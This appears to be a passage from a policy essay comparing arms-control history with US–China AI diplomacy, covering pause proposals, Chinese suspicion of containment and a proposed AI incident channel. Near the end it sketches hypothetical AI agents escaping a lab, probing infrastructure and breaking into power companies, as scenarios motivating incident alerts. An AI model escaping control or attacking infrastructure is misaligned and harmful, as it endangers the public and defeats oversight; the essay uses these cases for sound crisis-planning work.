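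Khrushchev refused each time. The Soviets argued that a partial ban would make underground testing respectable, which is the kind of objection a supporter of a comprehensive ban would raise. But the Soviet Union also had weapons it wanted to test. It broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, and at the end of October it set off the largest bomb ever exploded. Those plans gave it a reason to refuse an atmospheric ban whatever it thought about underground tests, so the demand for a comprehensive ban may have been more an excuse than a cause.

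The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both leaders. Most accounts of the treaty attribute it in large part to the crisis and to the open quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, which left Khrushchev with less reason to protect Chinese interests. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has also linked the treaty to a wider understanding about Germany, under which West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, though he also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. The Americans refused to link the two, and the Soviets dropped the demand for a pact. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

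Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped bring about the partial treaty, although the group he had co-founded, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, wanted all testing to end. He visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963, carried messages between him and Kennedy, and urged Kennedy to make the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June. Cousins then organised public support for the treaty when it went to the Senate. He is a good example of someone with a sweeping aim who worked hard for a modest measure, which he could do because he was willing to accept the smaller deal.

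The long talks on a comprehensive ban probably also helped, because they made scientists from both sides work out what instruments could detect. That work showed exactly which part of a ban required inspectors, so the negotiators could then drop that part. However, public fear of fallout might have produced an atmospheric ban without the earlier talks, and the available facts about Soviet motives don't settle whether it would have.

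In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both included a hotline between heads of government in their draft treaties on general and complete disarmament, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July. The Soviets offered it only as part of the full programme, which included abolishing armies. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In December the Americans proposed agreeing on the hotline separately. The Soviets accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement for a teleprinter line on 20 June.

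This is the best historical case of a modest measure being held up because it was packaged with a sweeping one, though the harm lasted less than a year. The grand plan also produced a useful small idea, since both sides had already written that they wanted such a link. They agreed to it only when Moscow stopped treating it as part of the grand plan.

Supporters of a comprehensive ban had a different complaint about the partial test ban treaty of 1963. Testing moved underground, and once the fallout was gone, most of the public lost interest. The United States carried out well over half of all its nuclear tests after it signed the treaty. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Some people fear that an AI hotline would relieve the pressure for anything stronger. The partial ban is a real precedent for that fear, but it removed a harm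 that voters could see, which the 1963 hotline did not.

### The zero option, 1981 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan opened with a demand that became known as the *zero option*. He would cancel the whole deployment if Moscow scrapped every SS-20 and its older missiles of similar range. He was asking the Soviets to destroy missiles they already had in exchange for NATO not installing new ones. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought the demand unrealistic. Critics suspected that some Pentagon officials liked the proposal because Moscow would reject it.

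On 16 July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. Neither government had authorised it. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe. The United States would give up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and rely on slower cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia. Officials in Washington objected to giving up the Pershing while Moscow kept its own fast missiles. Moscow also rejected the package, so the zero option does not fully explain its failure.

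The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. For more than a year the two governments held no talks on nuclear arms. Despite this breakdown over the large demand, they agreed in July 1984 to upgrade the hotline so that it could send documents and maps by fax. Nobody had made the upgrade depend on the missiles.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but the meeting failed because Gorbachev insisted that any deal also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on the missiles separately, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres,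 which went further than Reagan's original demand. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors monitoring the other.

Admirers of Reagan credit his firmness. The missiles NATO installed gave Moscow something to bargain for, and Reagan kept asking for zero when many allies would have settled for less. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen gave most of the credit to the change of thinking in Moscow. He traced the zero option to West German social democrats and the peace movement, and said Reagan adopted it for his own reasons. The timing favours Risse-Kappen's account. Reagan's demand and the missiles were both in place in 1983, and the Soviets responded by walking out of the talks. They agreed to a treaty only after they had a leader who wanted to cut military spending and did not think that every Soviet missile made the country safer.

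The opening demand still mattered once Gorbachev was ready. Several Western politicians and generals were uneasy about losing the missiles, which they valued for tying American nuclear forces to the defence of Europe. But Washington had publicly asked for zero for years and could hardly refuse when Moscow agreed. Public rhetoric therefore pushed the government towards an agreement, whereas it had led Baruch to reject a compromise. A bold demand can have this effect even if some of its backers never meant it.

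Zero was also simpler to verify than a compromise would have been. If a treaty allows 100 mobile missiles, an inspector who sees one has to work out whether it exceeds the limit, whereas under a ban any missile is a violation. In 1963, by contrast, the smaller deal had been easier to verify, because negotiators dropped the part that needed inspectors.

The bold demand may therefore have delayed limits by five years and led to the complete removal of a class of weapons. In hindsight, the result was worth the delay. But nobody could have known in 1982 that Gorbachev would come to power, and an official in 1984 would have had strong reasons to regret the lost compromise.

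### The campaign against autonomous weapons since 2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, launched publicly in April 2013 and called for a treaty banning weapons that pick and attack targets without human control. Of the four cases, this one is the most similar to today's AI campaigns, because outsiders made the demand and the technology is partly the same. UN talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

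The smaller measures came more quickly. In 2019 the members adopted a set of non-binding guiding principles. In 2021 the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, and in February 2023 it launched, outside the UN talks, a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Under the declaration, governments should keep military AI systems within the law, test them properly and be able to switch them off. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

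The campaign for a ban may have helped produce the declaration. A government under pressure to accept a treaty has a motive to offer something milder, and American diplomats had long presented voluntary norms as the better alternative. That would be a kind of radical flank effect, in which a bold demand moves an opponent to make a modest proposal. But the US military also had its own reasons to want other countries to test their weapons. Either way, nearly ten years of campaigning for a ban did not prevent a modest measure, which the United States pursued outside the forum where the ban was stalled.

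In that forum, an expert group had until the end of 2026 to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules that year. As the deadline approached, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for treaty negotiations. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

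The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, recorded how the key phrase changed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives roughly this sequence:

| When | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
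| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives such as "consider and formulate" in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
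| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Almost every change after Thursday was a concession by the majority. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, and the majority kept looking for wording they might accept. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. The Swiss chair called it a significant step forward, and a diplomat from the pro-treaty side told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

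This conference is evidence that high opening demands do not reliably pull settlements upwards. About 100 governments supported a formal demand on the same scale as the final text, but the new mandate is only a little stronger than the old one. It moves the experts from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating an instrument. Russia would have been content with no agreement, so it had no need to meet the majority partway. The same lesson applies to any AI proposal that needs the consent of a government satisfied with the status quo.

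Many campaigners now want to leave the consensus forum. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the outcome delayed the problem for another two years. Supporters of a treaty could write one among themselves, as governments did with landmines in 1997. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, so the example has limited relevance to US–China talks, where any agreement needs both countries.

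### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Who made the bold demand | What became of the smaller measure | What changed before any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Both governments | Scientific exchange dropped out of the talks | Relations grew worse |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Campaigners, then governments | Partial ban and hotline signed in 1963, separately | The Cuban missile crisis |
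| Missiles in Europe, 1981–87 | The US government, using an idea from the peace movement | Both governments rejected the 1982 compromise | A new Soviet leader |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Campaigners, then about 100 governments | Voluntary declaration launched in 2023, outside the UN | No single turning point |

Whether a small measure depended on a larger one seems to have mattered more than how bold the larger one was. The hotline was delayed while Moscow tied it to general disarmament, then agreed within months once it was separate. Gorbachev got a missile treaty after he stopped tying it to missile defence. The 1984 hotline upgrade and the 2023 declaration were separate from the start, and deadlock over larger demands did not delay them. This fits the earlier calculation that a bold demand is safer when smaller measures are negotiated separately. Part of the pattern is true by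 definition, though, because any small agreement that governments sign alone has become separate by then. Governments may also separate an agreement because they have already decided to sign it.

Who made the demand explains less about the outcome. Governments made both the 1946 proposal, which failed, and the 1981 proposal, which succeeded. Campaigners contributed to the test ban and the zero option, mostly by making the subject too prominent for leaders to ignore. In both cases, governments signed what the campaigners had first asked for only once someone in power had separate reasons to want it.

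The Cuban Missile Crisis helped bring about the hotline because it exposed a specific problem, slow messages, that was easy to fix. It did less for the comprehensive test ban, where the two sides still could not agree on inspections even after coming close to nuclear war. This suggests that an AI accident would most help the adoption of measures that could have prevented or limited that accident. No comparable crisis led to the INF Treaty. There were frightening moments in 1983, but agreement came four years later, under a different Soviet leader.

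An explanation based on the balance of power fits the three nuclear cases about as well as one based on the size of the opening demand. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its plan seemed to Moscow like a way of staying ahead. By 1963 and 1987 each side could destroy the other, and both had reason to want limits. If this explanation is right, the balance of power decided most of the outcome and the size of the opening demand mattered little.

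Four cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole atomic control episode as a single observation, which one large shock might have changed, and advise readers to study how people made decisions rather than rely on the outcome. If we count the INF Treaty as the one clear success for a bold demand out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 to 81 percent, even assuming the cases are a random sample. In fact, the sample is skewed towards cases that are famous because they failed dramatically or succeeded against expectations. Quiet agreements that began with a modest request, such as the 1972 US–Soviet deal on avoiding incidents at sea, rarely appear in this debate.

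A larger sample would be hard to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War, one of which governments have abandoned.

### Where AI differs

AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count launchers, and from 1988 American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of each other's missile factories. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nobody can examine a model the way inspectors examine a reactor, so governments should prefer measures that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as crisis lines and human control over lethal force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* offers somewhat more hope for rules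 on training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips, because inspectors could find the chips.

If verification is the obstacle, the test ban is the nearest precedent, and it supports small measures. Like the partial test ban, an incident channel needs no inspectors. A verified pause would revive the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, this time of data centres instead of suspicious tremors. A total ban, which kept the SS-20 agreement simple, would be hard to reproduce for AI. Governments could scrap every SS-20 but will not scrap every advanced chip, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

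Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and missiles. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of striking back, and that AI has no obvious point like that. A superpower with thousands of warheads could give up a few hundred missiles and stay safe, but a government that thinks a slightly better model might decide a war will find any limit harder to accept. The negotiators in 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, while many of the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

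The speed of technological change may matter most. The missiles that worried NATO in 1981 were much the same in 1987, so Reagan could wait for a better Soviet leader and still get the treaty he had asked for. If the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, it will shrink by a factor of about 240 in five years. If AI talks took as long as the INF negotiations, governments would have to completely rewrite any training cap proposed at the start before they could sign it. Holding out for a larger agreement is therefore a worse bet for AI than it was for missiles, unless smaller agreements go ahead in the meantime.

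## Whether Beijing reads bold proposals as containment

Some people expect Chinese leaders to see an AI pause as a way for the United States to stay ahead, which is how Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. *Containment suspicion* is the belief in Beijing that a safety proposal is meant to hold back China's technology. If bold proposals provoke this suspicion, they could also spoil talks on modest measures.

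Chinese commentators often voice the suspicion that bold proposals are meant to contain China, but its cause is less clear. If it depends mostly on how much a proposal asks for, a call for a global pause would provoke more suspicion than a proposal to share information. If it depends mostly on who makes the proposal, Beijing would react worse to a company it already distrusts than to a nonprofit or a scientist. And if the cause is American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, even small proposals would meet suspicion, and commentators would voice it even when nobody is discussing a pause.

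Chinese suspicion of containment predates Anthropic's June 2026 call for a conditional pause. In March 2025, the state-run newspaper Global Times published *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, which complained about chip bans and American pressure on allies to join them. In March 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that China widely sees "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of security.

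Official and scholarly sources carry different weight. China's leaders and ministries state the government's position, while state media often hint at it. Scholars publish their own views, within limits the government sets, and may influence officials without speaking for them.

### Fudan's reading of Anthropic's pause

The fullest Chinese response to a bold proposal came from five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their analysis, published on 17 June 2026, explained Anthropic's pause proposal largely by the company's own interests. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. It published its pause paper on 4 June and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The researchers argue that a reputation for safety raises the company's value, and that the figures it offered as a warning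 about AI's progress also served to advertise its technology to investors. They cite analysts who think a pause would protect Anthropic's market position by keeping out newcomers. They also note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the 2023 pause letter.

Anthropic's defence work gave them another reason for doubt. Its Claude models were the first frontier models cleared for the US government's classified networks. The researchers cite press reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency use it and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic forbids using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers think these limits mainly protect people in the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why a company that reportedly helps a US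 intelligence agency plan cyberattacks should be trusted to design a global pause.

The Fudan researchers were plainly suspicious, but they did not argue that Anthropic designed the pause to hold China back. They came closest when they warned that corporate calls for a pause could become "instruments of geopolitical competition". They took much of their criticism from Americans. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called its approach "fear-based marketing". Criticism borrowed from Anthropic's American critics is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese reaction.

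The researchers did object to the size of the proposal, but on practical grounds. They share the common doubts about verification and the speed of AI's progress, and add that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers. These objections would apply to a global pause whoever proposed it.

Chinese state media had already accused Anthropic of containment before it proposed a pause. On 14 May the company published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", a paper on how to keep America ahead. It called the export controls on chips "incredibly successful" and complained that Chinese labs were exploiting loopholes in them. On 1 June, three days before the pause paper, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which accused the company of advising Washington on "how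 to contain China's AI sector". This was a fair description of the May paper. When Anthropic then asked the world to consider stopping together, Chinese readers had good reason to read that proposal in light of the May paper.

### The state broadcaster's conditions

The charge of containment became much more explicit before the AI talks planned for September. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Chinese officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post is therefore better evidence of official thinking than a scholar's essay, though the government can still disown it.

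The post set two conditions for substantive talks. First, the two sides would have to jointly draw the line between security threats and technological competition. Second, the United States would have to prove that its rules bound American companies before asking anything of Chinese ones. The post said Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, make them disclose how their identification mechanisms work, and submit those mechanisms to outside audits. This second condition drew on a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent.

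Neither condition mentions a pause. The writers were responding to American discussion of how to get China to restrict "AI models with dangerous capabilities". They described American "control" as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". So the summer's strongest accusation of containment was a response to a much narrower idea than a pause, and the writers objected mainly to who would write the rules.

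The Center for American Progress argued that Washington had already mostly met the second condition. Washington had forced Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, while Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) were exempt from the government's review framework. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law would require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

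This seems too generous. The condition was that the United States prove its rules applied, but the framework was secret. The action against Anthropic's models was also an export control, which Fudan's researchers describe as an order to cut off everyone who was not American, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic chose to withdraw the models from all its customers. Beijing could easily see the best example of Washington restraining an American company as another case of denying technology to foreigners.

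Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre that published the analysis of Anthropic, had made a similar point about authorship in May. According to aisafetychina, she wanted AI cooperation to follow three principles:

- Under *reciprocity*, both countries would exchange incident reports, methods of testing models and ways of detecting deepfakes. China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".
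- *Bounded scope* would confine cooperation to high-risk problems rather than civilian AI in general.
- *Openness* would give developing countries a say, so that a few technological powers could not run AI governance as a closed club.

The first principle could rule out even a very small measure. Cai would presumably object to a glossary that American officials wrote and asked China to sign, but a much larger agreement could satisfy her if both sides drafted it. Her second principle depends on size, since a cap on all large training runs would affect plenty of ordinary civilian AI. Her view is also a scholar's opinion, and it comes from the same centre as the analysis of Anthropic, so the two are not independent.

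### Chips for safety

*Linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. The best-known example in AI diplomacy is the "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer writes that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. At the official talks in Geneva that year, the American delegation wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted.

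McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He thinks Chinese leaders would see any limit on their AI as arms control, and notes that Chinese military strategists believe concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If he is right, some of Beijing's stated suspicion is a bargaining tactic. Officials who want chips have a reason to complain of containment whatever Washington proposes, and would do so even if no one campaigned for a pause. But the much tighter export controls McGuire recommends would give sincere Chinese officials good reason to suspect containment.

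Chinese scholars also connect chips to safety. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. It describes how Washington partly relaxed its chip controls in 2026 without gaining much trust. The Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. The testing requirement made people in China worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips.

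Export controls affect how people read safety proposals partly because both restrict computing power. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. A treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would reduce the danger from new models, but it would also preserve an enormous American advantage. An official in Beijing could not tell from the treaty's text which effect its drafters wanted. According to a column reprinted by Jewish World Review in September 2026, Chinese officials have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and fear that it will use "AI safety" the same way.

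Whether a pause would hold China back depends on its design. Suppose that American labs are eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates, and that Chinese labs are closing the gap by four months a year. If every lab stops for a year, the American lead stays at eight months instead of shrinking to four, which favours the United States. If the agreement stops only labs whose models have reached the current American level, Chinese labs can continue until they reach it too. They would catch up in eight months if they moved at the pace American labs did, so this design favours China. Both designs could be called a global pause. Anthropic's version would apply to developers "at or near" the frontier, so it would probably stop the leading Chinese labs as well.

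### What Chinese leaders say about control

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements suggesting that Chinese leaders make large safety proposals themselves, so Beijing presumably does not reject such proposals simply because they are large. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and that July Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible.

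President Xi Jinping went further on 17 July 2026 in Shanghai, when he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in the city. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control", early warning and emergency response systems, and laws to keep AI under human control. He spoke about six weeks after Anthropic's pause paper was published.

MIRI wants a treaty, so it had reason to choose encouraging statements, and none of the officials it quotes endorsed a pause. China gives up little by calling for global governance while the United States refuses it. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Xi also promoted open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" in the same speech. The new organisation has 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Xi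 seems to want international rules that China helps to write and that leave Chinese companies free to give their models away. Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down after employees of American labs published their letter on pacing.

Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, who help lead China's AI safety institute, evidently did not regard everyone who makes bold proposals as trying to contain China, though they do not speak for the government. Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 pause letter. In April 2026 both men joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the existential threat of AI, and their government did not stop them. Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence five months later.

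Chinese media also sometimes separate the warnings about AI from the hostility to China that accompanies them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese sources covered four Western essays on the future of AI. All four essays made US–China competition a central theme, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and the figure was 18 percent for "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's Amodei. People who read only this coverage would find less to resent than readers of the essays, though officials who follow the subject closely have probably read the essays themselves.

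When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their positions were the reverse of those in the containment argument. Xi said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected international rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

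Trump did not reject cooperation altogether. He said that "superintelligence", his preferred word for AI, had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese account says he also called for cooperation on it, but describes no specific mechanism. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the two met amid new friction over American chip restrictions, which did not stop Xi from asking for coordination. Xi's request was vague enough to commit him to nothing, so it does not show that he would accept a pause. Still, the main obstacle to global rules that day was American, and Trump's objection was similar to Cai's, since neither wants to live under rules that somebody else has written.

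### How Beijing received narrow proposals

Chinese responses to small American proposals help show whether a proposal's size affects how Beijing reads it. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. It would have placed no limit on either government. Fudan University's researchers thought it offered a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat", and in September Xiao called misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke also urged cooperation against terrorists' use of AI.

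Even so, Bessent's proposal met some suspicion. He had said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). He had also spoken of putting "U.S. values" into AI practices and spreading them worldwide, which the Fudan researchers took as an ambition to set global norms. Their wariness had little to do with the size of the protocol. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had even hinted at a broader agenda than Bessent's, saying that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

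American measures against Chinese open-weight models drew a much angrier response. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials accused Moonshot of *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers), and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), flatly rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries practised distillation. According to Xiao, the ministry also accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

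On 8 September three American security agencies warned companies about distillation and recommended defences. The warning made no demands of China, but the Commerce Ministry replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Both official responses were much harsher than anything the ministries are known to have said about a pause. The day after Anthropic's pause paper came out, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about AI rivalry, though not about the pause. Its spokesperson replied only that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on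 June 5, 2026* (2026).

The comparison is imperfect because an accusation of theft is not a safety proposal, and any government would resent it. Still, the case shows that even a narrow American measure can provoke a furious response.

### What the suspicion follows

| American proposal or action | Size | Chinese reaction | Who reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (nonprofit, March 2023) | Maximal | Yi Zeng signed | A scientist |
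| Tighter chip controls (Anthropic, May 2026) | Restricts China only | Accusation of containment | A state newspaper |
| Protocol on non-state actors (Treasury, May 2026) | Modest | Interest, with some wariness about American values | Scholars |
| Conditional pause (Anthropic, June 2026) | Maximal | Doubts about motives and verification | Scholars |
| Possible sanctions over Kimi K3 (Treasury, summer 2026) | Restricts China only | "AI hegemonism" | Commerce Ministry |
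| Limits on models with dangerous capabilities (American officials, August 2026) | Narrow | Accusation of containment | An account linked to the state broadcaster |
| Incident alert system (Treasury, September 2026) | Modest | Agreement on a channel within days | The government |

The size of a proposal explains little of this pattern. The 2023 letter gained a Chinese signature, while a discussion about a limited class of models provoked the broadcaster's attack. However, no government has formally proposed a pause, so Beijing has never had to answer one officially. Its ministries may have said little because they saw no need to respond to a company or a petition, and they might well respond more coldly to a formal American proposal. Xiao writes that Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation, whereas Western diplomats expect to build trust through rules and mechanisms.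 If so, a larger agreement would need more trust before talks could begin.

Who makes a proposal matters somewhat more. Anthropic attracted far more hostility than campaigners did, largely because it had lobbied for export controls. But Bessent's hostile reputation did not make his modest proposal unacceptable to Beijing. He had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions during the summer, and Beijing still agreed to an incident channel after he proposed an alert system in September.

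Export controls and similar restrictions best explain the suspicion. Chinese critics complain mostly about them, and much of Anthropic's bad reputation in China comes from supporting them. They cannot be the whole explanation, because they were in force both when Beijing accepted the channel and when its media attacked other ideas. The poorly received proposals would have restricted Chinese AI on terms set in the United States, much as export controls do, whereas the channel applied equally to both countries and did not restrict Chinese models.

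Many bold proposals would fail this test because of their enforcement provisions. The Sanders–Casar bill relies partly on export controls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put large clusters of chips under monitoring and keep the production of advanced chips in a few countries. People who already fear backdoors in the H200 are unlikely to welcome American monitoring of their data centres. Campaigners could reduce the problem while still asking for the same pause if they left out export controls and let both governments design the inspections.

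So far, suspicion of such proposals has not extended to the smallest measures. The broadcaster's account accused Washington of containment on 30 August. Less than four weeks later, the two presidents agreed to the channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They did so even though Washington had only partly met the account's second condition.

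## What delayed the US–China AI incident channel and what produced it

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an AI incident channel in September 2026, almost 28 months after *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed one. That proposal came out on 3 June 2024, about three weeks after American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva. We should be able to find evidence that bold proposals caused some of the delay if they crowd out modest ones, or that they contributed to the agreement if they help.

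Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, modelled the idea on the 1963 hotline and on a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other of accidents with nuclear weapons. In one of his scenarios, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington wants Beijing to know that nobody ordered the drone's actions. In another, China learns that an AI from a third country's laboratory is gathering money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Ruhl thought the proposal was politically feasible partly because it avoided the dispute over chips. An American national security commission and a senior colonel in the Chinese military had each looked to the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a model for something similar.

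### How an alert would work

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a more detailed design. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

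Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California and starts breaking into power companies in both countries. Under one version of the design, the laboratory tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. Its engineers help the State Department write a short factual notice on what the system is, when it got out and how to block it. China's Foreign Ministry passes the notice to technical staff at the Cyberspace Administration, who block the agent's traffic and report what they see. Neither side uses the channel to assign blame or gather intelligence.

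The two countries already have a presidential hotline, set up in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, agreed in 2008. But a call on the military link needs 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. Karson and Koh add that the people on these lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for one. The channel Karson and Koh propose would have technical staff who hold regular exchanges, so that they would know each other before a crisis.

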